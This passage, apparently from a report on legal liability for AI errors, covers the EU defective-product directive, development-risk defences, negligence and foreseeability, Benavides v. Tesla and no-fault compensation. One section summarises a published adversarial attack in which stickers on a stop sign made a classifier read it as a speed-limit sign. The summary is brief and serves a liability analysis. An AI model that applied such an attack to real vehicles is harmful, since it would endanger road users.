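The European Union has had common rules on defective products since 1985. According to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*, they are meant to strike a fair balance between consumers and producers. The EU updated them in 2024 with Directive 2024/2853, which covers products that manufacturers place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still applies to older products. Member states have until the same date to write the new rules into national law, so the woman would sue under a national statute, whose details may differ from country to country.

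The directive settles whether software is a product by including it in the definition. Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's ability to keep learning, any recall, and the safety rules that apply to it. A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, which reduces Wagner's concern that only the best algorithm would pass.

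One item in the directive's list resembles the "perfection tax". If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, the court must consider its failure to do so. An automatic emergency brake is such a product, and a pedestrian detector arguably is too. But this is only one of several circumstances in the directive, so a manufacturer can still argue that nobody is entitled to expect a brake that never fails.

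The fleet's shared weights may help the woman. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that if a series of pacemakers or implanted defibrillators has a potential defect, a court can treat every device in the series as defective without proof that the particular device had failed. If the woman could show that this detector model is abnormally likely to miss people in some situation, similar reasoning could apply to every car that uses it.

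The claimant must still prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the car's recordings and the detector's test results. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product is defective.
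- The court must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement that was meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite the disclosure, she need only show that a defect is likely.

The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption. The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A car hitting a visible person on a crosswalk may seem an equally obvious malfunction, but the manufacturer would say that a detector with a 99.9% success rate was performing normally. Courts will have to decide whether a single collision like this is a malfunction, or whether that depends on how often such collisions happen.

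*Dissecting liabilities in adversarial surgical robot failures* (Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja, 2022) describes two Danish cases that show how hard such inferences can be without a presumption. In 1939 Denmark's Supreme Court held a producer of black treacle liable after cattle that ate it died and others on the same farm survived, although no vet could prove the cause clinically. In 2003 the same court rejected a rose grower's claim about peat. The roses had recovered after a change of peat, but an expert had found the original peat fit for use. The woman's lawyers would cite the treacle case, since no other cause explains the collision, while the manufacturer would cite the peat case, since its detector had passed every test.

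### Errors that nobody could have discovered

Even if the car is defective, the manufacturer may escape liability under the development-risk defence if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. In *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, Izquierdo Grau traces the defence to the thalidomide disaster, in which a drug for nausea in pregnancy caused severe malformations in thousands of babies. Member states disagreed about whether a producer should be liable for a danger that was still unknown to science. The 1985 directive included the defence but allowed each country to remove it. Finland and Luxembourg removed it for all products, and some other countries removed it for particular products, such as medicines. The new directive lets countries keep such rules.

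In a 1997 case against the United Kingdom, the Court of Justice ruled that the standard is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, provided that it was accessible, regardless of what the manufacturer itself knew. As an example of inaccessible knowledge, the court's adviser described a study that a researcher in Manchuria publishes only in Chinese in a local journal, which a European producer could hardly be expected to find. Izquierdo Grau points out that machine translation now makes such ignorance harder to excuse. Under the new directive, the manufacturer also has to keep up with new knowledge for as long as it controls the car through software updates.

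Izquierdo Grau, writing about the Commission's 2022 proposal for the directive, argued that the EU should abolish the defence for AI or interpret it very narrowly. Otherwise manufacturers could use a system's unpredictability as an excuse for the harm it causes.

Published work on instability weakens the defence, though the experiments matter more than the theorems. Every developer of image classifiers has had access to the findings of Szegedy and colleagues since 2013. Theorem 2.2 concerns specially constructed tasks, so a claimant can't use it to show that this detector's weakness was discoverable.

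The manufacturer would therefore describe the defect more narrowly. It would concede that detectors in general make unexpected mistakes, but say that nobody could have known this one would miss this woman. It might add that verification is NP-complete, so no known method can quickly find every error in every network.

Courts have considered this argument for other products. In 1995 Germany's highest civil court ruled on a mineral-water bottle that had exploded because of a tiny crack. The producer could not have detected the crack, but the court refused to apply the defence because the danger of such cracks was well known. In 2001 an English judge reached the same result for blood transfusions infected with hepatitis C. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus but at first had no test for it. The judge held that once a risk is known, a producer can't rely on the defence just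 because it can't identify the affected bags. In deciding whether the blood was defective, he also treated it as irrelevant that the infection couldn't be avoided, but later English judges have disagreed on that point.

An unexplained miss by a pedestrian detector closely resembles the infected blood. Everyone in the industry knows that some misses will occur, but nobody can predict which ones. If courts follow the German and English decisions, the defence will rarely succeed. Even if a court accepted the manufacturer's narrower description, the manufacturer would have to show that the available search methods could not have found the error. In 2021 Dunn and colleagues published a practical way to search for errors, so a company that had tested its detector only with random noise would find this hard to show.

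### Known and unavoidable dangers

The same public knowledge could also help a manufacturer sued in Denmark, where courts can refuse to call a product defective if the harm it causes is "systemic damage". Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja explain that the manufacturer must show the danger was both known and unavoidable. In a case reported in 2015, a smoker with cancer lost his claim against a tobacco company because everyone knew the danger of cigarettes and no smoker could avoid it.

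Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja apply the test to surgical robots that injure a patient because of a cyberattack, and doubt that a manufacturer would pass. The danger has to be known for the particular product, and judges don't accept vague statements, so general knowledge that connected devices can be hacked isn't enough. Some attacks may be unavoidable, such as those through a hospital network that the manufacturer doesn't control, but the manufacturer could defend the robot against many others. Even if it showed that the danger was both known and unavoidable, the judges could still decline to apply the test.

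A carmaker would face the same problems in the crosswalk case. A general notice that AI makes mistakes would probably be too vague. A published statement that this detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 at dusk would be specific enough to make the danger known, but it would also raise the question of why the car drives at normal speed at dusk. The manufacturer would have to show that no other sensor, rule or speed would have prevented the collision to prove that the danger was unavoidable. Theorem 2.2 doesn't show that the error was unavoidable even for the network alone, because it also proves that a larger, stable network exists for the same task.

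The smoker had also chosen to smoke, whereas the woman only crossed the road. A danger familiar to engineers may be unknown to the people the cars might hit.

A manufacturer would struggle to use both defences at once, because it would have to argue that science could not have revealed the defect (for development risk) and that the danger was common knowledge (for systemic damage). It could try to argue that the general risk was known but the particular error was not, but the German and English courts rejected that distinction in the bottle and blood cases.

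## Foreseeability and the division of responsibility

The product-defect rules in the previous section apply mainly to manufacturers and sellers. A negligence claim can reach anyone whose carelessness contributed to an injury, including a taxi company that runs driverless cars or a lawyer who files a chatbot's invented citations. The claimant has to show that the defendant could have foreseen the harm and did not take reasonable care to prevent it. Lawyers disagree about whether a claimant can show this when the harm comes from a network whose individual mistakes nobody can predict.

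### The rat and the gasoline

Curtis Karnow, a lawyer who later became a judge in California, argued in 1996 that interacting intelligent programs would often cause harm in ways no programmer could foresee, which would leave courts without anyone to blame. Later writers have raised similar doubts about learned systems. Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that AI agents pose to other people.

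A defendant usually doesn't have to foresee the details of an accident to be liable for it. In *United Novelty v. Daniels* (1949), a young man was cleaning coin-operated machines with gasoline in a small room where a gas heater burned with an open flame. A rat ran out of a machine with gasoline on its fur, caught fire at the heater and ran back. The explosion killed the man. Nobody could have predicted the rat, but an explosion is the obvious danger of using gasoline near a flame, and Mississippi's Supreme Court held the man's employer liable.

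By the same reasoning, a manufacturer that knows its detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 can foresee that one of its cars will eventually hit somebody, even without knowing who, where or why.

This is a good answer on foreseeability, but the claimant must also show that the defendant failed to take a reasonable precaution. That was easy in *Daniels*, where the employer could have insisted on a different cleaning fluid or an unlit heater. Either would have worked against every possible source of ignition, including rats. Some precautions against a detector's errors are equally general, such as a second sensor or a lower speed near crosswalks. But a manufacturer that has already taken every reasonable precaution isn't negligent, however foreseeable the next collision may be. Karnow's worry about uncompensated victims therefore remains, because careful companies will still cause some foreseeable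 injuries.

### A calculated "tipping point"

In *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) try to strengthen the case for foreseeability with a calculation. Their example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. They argue that such fabrication results partly from a mechanism that flips a language model's output at a calculable step.

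The model is a single attention head, the part of a language model that sets how much weight each earlier token (a word or piece of a word) gets in choosing the next one. It has only four kinds of token, each represented by a list of three numbers. The third number is always zero and is left out here.

| Type | What it stands for | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| A | Undisputed facts | (0.4, −0.3) |
| B | Correct legal reasoning | (0.8, 0) |
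| C | An unsettled legal question | (−0.2, −0.2) |
| D | A fabricated authority | (0.9, 0.5) |

The model scores two tokens against each other by multiplying their first numbers, multiplying their second numbers and adding the results. At each step it averages all the tokens so far, giving more weight to those that score highly against the latest one. It then outputs the type that scores highest against this average.

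The lawyer's prompt is ACCA, which is two facts and two parts of an unsettled question. The model first repeats the facts with two more A tokens, then produces six B tokens of correct reasoning. At that point the average is (0.590, −0.107), and the scores for the next token are

B: 0.8 × 0.590 = 0.472

D: 0.9 × 0.590 + 0.5 × (−0.107) = 0.477

D is now slightly ahead, so the model fabricates a case. Restrepo and colleagues point out that a lawyer who had checked the first few paragraphs would have come to trust the tool just before it failed. They conclude that fabrication is a foreseeable engineering risk, which undermines the excuse that the tool was a "black box".

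The arithmetic is right, but the outcome depends on the assigned numbers. As B tokens accumulate, the average approaches B's own numbers, so B's score approaches 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 while D's approaches 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Any long enough run of correct reasoning must therefore end in fabrication. If D's first number were 0.7 instead of 0.9, the model would never fabricate anything.

The example also contradicts part of their explanation. In their model, the unsettled question delays the fabrication, although they call it the main destabilising element. C scores −0.28 against D and −0.16 against B, so each C token raises the score of correct reasoning relative to invention. With the same four A tokens but without the two C tokens, the model fabricates after four correct tokens instead of six. The model also produces only D tokens after the first one, whereas real chatbots often mix genuine and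 invented citations.

Restrepo and colleagues call the model a deliberate simplification. A real language model has many layers and heads and billions of parameters, and it doesn't always choose the highest-scoring token. They compare their approach to physics, where simplified models of atoms can correctly predict how a whole material behaves. The same may be true here, but they don't report a test of it. Such a test would involve measuring the same quantities inside a real language model, predicting where its brief will go wrong, and comparing the prediction with what it writes.

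Even a successful test wouldn't settle the legal question, because an event can be calculable without being foreseeable. A pedestrian detector normally gives the same answer every time it receives the same image, so an engineer can calculate a miss by running the network on that image, but only once the image is available.

Foreseeability doesn't depend on the model. The judge in *Mata* sanctioned the lawyers in June 2023, after the case had made national news. In July 2024, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 directed lawyers to understand the limits of generative AI before using it for clients. Kalai and colleagues' explanation of why language models guess also gives a better reason to expect errors on obscure facts. A lawyer who knows any of this can foresee an invented citation, and looking up every case before filing is as simple a precaution as the one in *Daniels*.

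Restrepo and colleagues accept that courts don't need their theory to sanction lawyers, and note that sanctions depend on how the lawyers behaved. The lawyers in *Mata* kept vouching for the invented cases after the court had questioned them. In *United States v. Cohen*, the judge imposed no sanctions because nobody had established bad faith.

### What each party could know and prevent

Several parties may have contributed to an injury, and each had different information. For a driverless taxi, the division looks roughly like this:

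| Party | What it could know | What it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test results, known weaknesses, incidents across the fleet | Errors with a known remedy, driving outside the operating domain |
| Deployer (the taxi company) | Local roads and weather, the condition of its cars | Dirty sensors, missed updates, service on unsuitable roads |
| User (the passenger) | Warnings and advertising | Very little once the car is moving |
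| Attacker | The intended harm | The attack |

The user's position varies most from case to case. A passenger in the back seat can't correct the detector, but the driver of a car with driver assistance can watch the road, and a lawyer has time to check a citation. It is reasonable to expect more of users who have the time and means to catch a mistake.

Deployers often depend on what the developer tells them. A taxi company that doesn't know the detector misses more people at dusk has no reason to take its cars off the road then. If the developer knew and didn't tell the company, most of the blame should fall on the developer. If the developer gave a clear warning and the company ignored it to earn more fares, much of the blame shifts to the company.

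### When somebody attacks the predictor

In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier labeled it a speed-limit sign in 85% of video frames filmed from a moving car. If somebody did this on a public road and a car ran the stop sign, the attacker would clearly be at fault, but it is harder to say whether the developer would share the liability.

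The developer would argue that the attacker's crime was a superseding cause, an intervening act that relieves earlier wrongdoers of liability. American courts generally reject this argument when the defendant should have guarded against the crime. For example, a hotel that fails to fix the lock on a guest's door may be liable for a burglary. Researchers have published attacks on image classifiers since 2013, so a developer can't plausibly claim that such an attack was a surprise.

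The claimant would still need to identify a reasonable precaution. Adversarial training may not qualify, because it can substantially reduce accuracy. Checking the camera's output against a stored map of stop signs is a stronger candidate, because it is inexpensive and also helps when a branch hides the sign. The developer's defense is strongest when the attack would have fooled a person too. For example, if the attacker had removed the sign, a careful human driver might also have driven through the intersection.

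Attackers are often impossible to find or unable to pay, so it matters whether the developer can subtract the attacker's share from the damages. In 1997 Florida's Supreme Court refused to let Wal-Mart do this after an unknown gunman shot a customer in a store's parking lot. The customer claimed that the store should have had better security, and the court would not let a careless defendant reduce its liability by pointing to the deliberate crime it should have prevented. The EU's new product liability directive similarly leaves the manufacturer's liability to the victim unchanged when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage.

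### Who has to prove negligence

The claimant normally has to prove every part of a negligence case, including what the defendant should have done differently. Courts make a limited exception for accidents that ordinarily don't happen without negligence, such as a barrel falling out of a warehouse window. The jury may then infer negligence from the accident itself.

Judges apply this exception cautiously. Law360's *Fla. Panel Nixes Negligence Inference In Motorcycle Crash* describes a November 2026 ruling on a passenger's claim against a motorcyclist whose bike had tipped over. The trial judge had told jurors they could infer that the motorcyclist was negligent unless he proved otherwise. The appeal court held that this instruction was wrong and ordered a new trial.

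The inference from an error to carelessness is particularly weak when the developer's network makes errors that care can't prevent. As with the malfunction doctrine, the more convincingly the developer shows that such errors are inherent, the less a single error reveals about its conduct.

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) lists further obstacles for claimants under English law. The claimant has to show that the risk was foreseeable when the product left the manufacturer's control, for instance by proving that the tests were inadequate. Meeting official minimum standards is generally evidence that the manufacturer was careful. The manufacturer may also take a known risk if there is real demand for the product, nobody could make it safer at reasonable cost, and the danger isn't out of proportion to the benefits.

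The developer holds most of the relevant evidence, so there is a good case for making it explain its conduct once a claimant has shown that its car hit her. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive that would have eased the burden of proof in negligence claims involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The presumptions described in the previous section help only people who sue over a defective product.

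### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In a Florida case, a jury divided responsibility between a manufacturer and a careless driver. The facts below come from the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pre-trial ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida that separates the facts the parties agreed on from those they disputed.

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S towards a T-intersection in Key Largo. He had switched on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. The car displayed a message that its cruise control would not brake. About a minute later he dropped his phone and reached down for it.

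The Tesla detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. It sounded no alarm and never applied its emergency brakes. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact, when the car was about 46 metres from the Tahoe, and showed a visual alert. The car hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was badly injured.

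McGee admitted that he hadn't been looking. An attentive driver could have seen the intersection clearly from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at 62 mph. But Tesla had reason to know how he drove. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash, he had already done enough to cause one lockout and was one warning chime away from another.

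Benavides' family and Angulo sued Tesla in strict liability, so they did not have to prove that it had been careless. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, an analysis by a law firm that represents defendants, explains that the judge dismissed their claims of a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation before trial. That left defective design and failure to warn. At trial, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, the plaintiffs argued that the car should have had three further features:

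- geofencing, which would have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on that road
- a camera to check that the driver was watching the road
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides' estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The first two awards are Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in total losses. McGee had settled separately, and Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

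Tesla (2025) asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, arguing that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries. She refused in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July, Florida's attorney general asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, or about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

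### What the jury was judging

The case offers little evidence about predictor errors, because the car had detected both the Tahoe and a pedestrian. In the Tempe crash, by contrast, the software never correctly classified the woman the car hit.

Two of the three missing features did not involve recognising objects. The owner's manual told drivers to use Autopilot's steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee use it on a two-lane rural road. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* traces arguments about use outside the operating domain to a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016. The second complaint concerned driver monitoring. The car checked for a hand on the steering wheel, and McGee had one there while he looked for his phone.

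The third feature, automatic braking, comes closer to a predictor's error. Tesla said it had designed the emergency brakes only for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a parked one, which would make the failure to brake a design limit. The plaintiffs' safety expert, Mary Cummings, believed the system had malfunctioned. The systems were so interdependent and opaque that she couldn't tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the brakes or they had failed independently, but the other two theories didn't depend on which had happened.

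The warning claim depended on what drivers understood. Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn drivers of the danger of not watching the road because that danger was obvious. Judge Bloom thought the proper question was whether the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was obvious. McGee knew he was responsible for the car but had thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would stop for obstacles. Cummings argued that the name misled people, and cited an internal Tesla survey in which nearly 7% of respondents thought it meant the car could drive itself.

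The evidence suggests the jurors were mainly judging how Tesla had managed a fallible system and its drivers, although the damages and the 33% figure don't show how much weight they gave to each theory. They did not need to decide whether neural networks are inherently flawed.

Foreseeability still mattered because, under Florida law, a product must be reasonably safe in any use the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. The plaintiffs argued that this included careless use. Tesla couldn't have predicted the dropped phone, just as the employer in *Daniels* couldn't have predicted the rat. But distracted drivers are a well-known danger of driver assistance, and Tesla's own records showed that McGee was one of them.

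The Chamber objects that the missing features weren't standard in 2019, and that Florida law judges a design by the knowledge and technology of its time. It also says no car on sale that year would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs had an answer to the objection about geofencing, because Cadillac's Super Cruise already restricted where drivers could use it and the NTSB had recommended such limits in 2017. The objection is stronger for automatic braking, since the plaintiffs' experts could not name a system that would have stopped the car. Braking for objects outside the lane would also cause more false alarms, and a car that brakes unnecessarily may be hit from behind.

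Tesla's argument about causation is also serious. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone and crashed even without Autopilot. Judge Bloom let the case proceed because an injury can have several causes, and the jury could reasonably find that Autopilot had made McGee less attentive. Still, the $243 million judgment has a real weakness, because nobody can prove what he would have done in an ordinary car.

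Few such disputes reach a verdict, so courts get few chances to clarify how drivers and manufacturers should share responsibility. For example, Tesla later settled on confidential terms a California case over a driver who died when his Model S hit a fire truck, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*.

### Three gaps

In *Benavides*, a human driver shared the blame. Burton and colleagues consider what happens when there is no driver to share it. They describe three gaps, all caused by the complexity of the surroundings, the complexity of the system, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines.

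The semantic gap is the difference between what people want a system to do and what its specification requires. It is similar to the missing specification discussed throughout this report. For example, a car might need to cross a solid line to get around an obstacle, but its developers can't list every situation in which that would be right.

The responsibility gap concerns moral blame. Following a tradition that goes back to Aristotle, Burton and colleagues hold that people deserve blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and understood what was likely to happen. An engineer who trained a detector three years ago may meet neither condition when it misses a particular pedestrian. Negligent ignorance is no excuse, though, so an engineer who never tested the detector at dusk can still deserve blame if it misses someone then.

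To narrow this gap, they suggest that engineers, ethicists and lawyers work through difficult scenarios together during design, revising their judgments and principles until these are consistent. The developers would then have made a deliberate choice that others could hold them to. This helps with dilemmas such as the solid line, but not with errors that nobody chose.

The liability gap means that a taxi company can reduce its liability by replacing drivers with machines, even if the machines are more dangerous. If a human driver carelessly hits a pedestrian, the company has to pay even if it chose and trained the driver well. This vicarious liability depends on the driver having committed a legal wrong, which software can't do because it isn't a legal person. If a driverless taxi makes the same mistake, the pedestrian has to prove that the company itself was careless or that the car was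 defective.

The liability gap can also appear when a person makes the final decision. Suppose a doctor reasonably follows a computer's advice on treating sepsis, and the advice is bad enough that a human adviser would have been negligent to give it. The patient may get no compensation, because the doctor wasn't negligent and the law doesn't treat a computer as capable of negligence.

Burton and colleagues propose closing the gap with a statute that would treat the system as a person solely to make its user liable. Their aim is "tech neutrality", meaning that the law should favour neither machines nor employees when both are equally dangerous. The proposal is attractive because the pedestrian would have the same claim whether a person or a machine was driving.

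It is hard to decide when a machine has done something that would be negligent in a person. The obvious method is to compare it with a careful human driver, but Wagner rejects this test because even a very safe fleet would often fail it. Failing the test often may be acceptable here, since a taxi company with human drivers also pays for their careless accidents, and the safer fleet would have far fewer claims to pay.

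### Paying without proving fault

Insurance can compensate victims without this comparison. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must pay the victim. It can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. The technical argument is then between two companies that can afford experts. Burton and colleagues point out, though, that the Act covers only vehicles, which already had to be insured.

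Insurers can also reward safety by charging less for cars with good records, but shared software makes the cars' risks harder to spread. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 human drivers who each have a 1% chance of causing a claim in a year. It can expect about 100 claims and will rarely see more than 130. If it covers 10,000 driverless cars with the same risk, and an update triples that risk for the whole year, it can expect about 300. The insurer would need larger reserves, or a government guarantee for the worst years.

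A compensation fund could cover uses of AI for which insurance isn't mandatory. In 1996, Karnow proposed something similar, a "Turing registry" that would certify intelligent programs, charge their developers a premium based on risk, and pay for the harm the programs caused, regardless of fault. This would also help victims of unidentified attackers. But someone would have to estimate each program's risk before certifying it, which is hard for rare failures, as the sections on testing explain.

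Since 1974, a public scheme in New Zealand has covered almost all accidental injuries, whatever caused them, and people who receive its benefits generally can't sue for compensation. A pedestrian hit by a driverless car there doesn't need to prove a defect, negligence or even a detector error. In return, she gives up the chance of a large award, and the scheme normally replaces no more than 80% of her lost earnings.

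The main objection to such schemes is that they weaken the incentive to prevent injuries. Charging each company according to the injuries its cars cause, instead of imposing a flat levy, would reduce this problem. A fund would also need a way to recover money from companies that ignored a known danger. Otherwise, a company would pay little more for injuries caused by serious misconduct than for those caused by bad luck.

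Funds may also reveal less than lawsuits about what went wrong. In *Benavides*, the plaintiffs' expert used an enhanced video from the car to show what it had detected before the crash. A fund that pays regardless of fault has little reason to recover such data. But it could require member manufacturers to hand over their crash records, and investigators could then look for patterns across many accidents that would not show up in a single lawsuit.

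No-fault payment, like strict liability, would be much harder to apply to language models than to cars. For example, a fund would have to decide whether a client lost a case because of an invented citation or because the case was weak, much as a court does in a malpractice suit.
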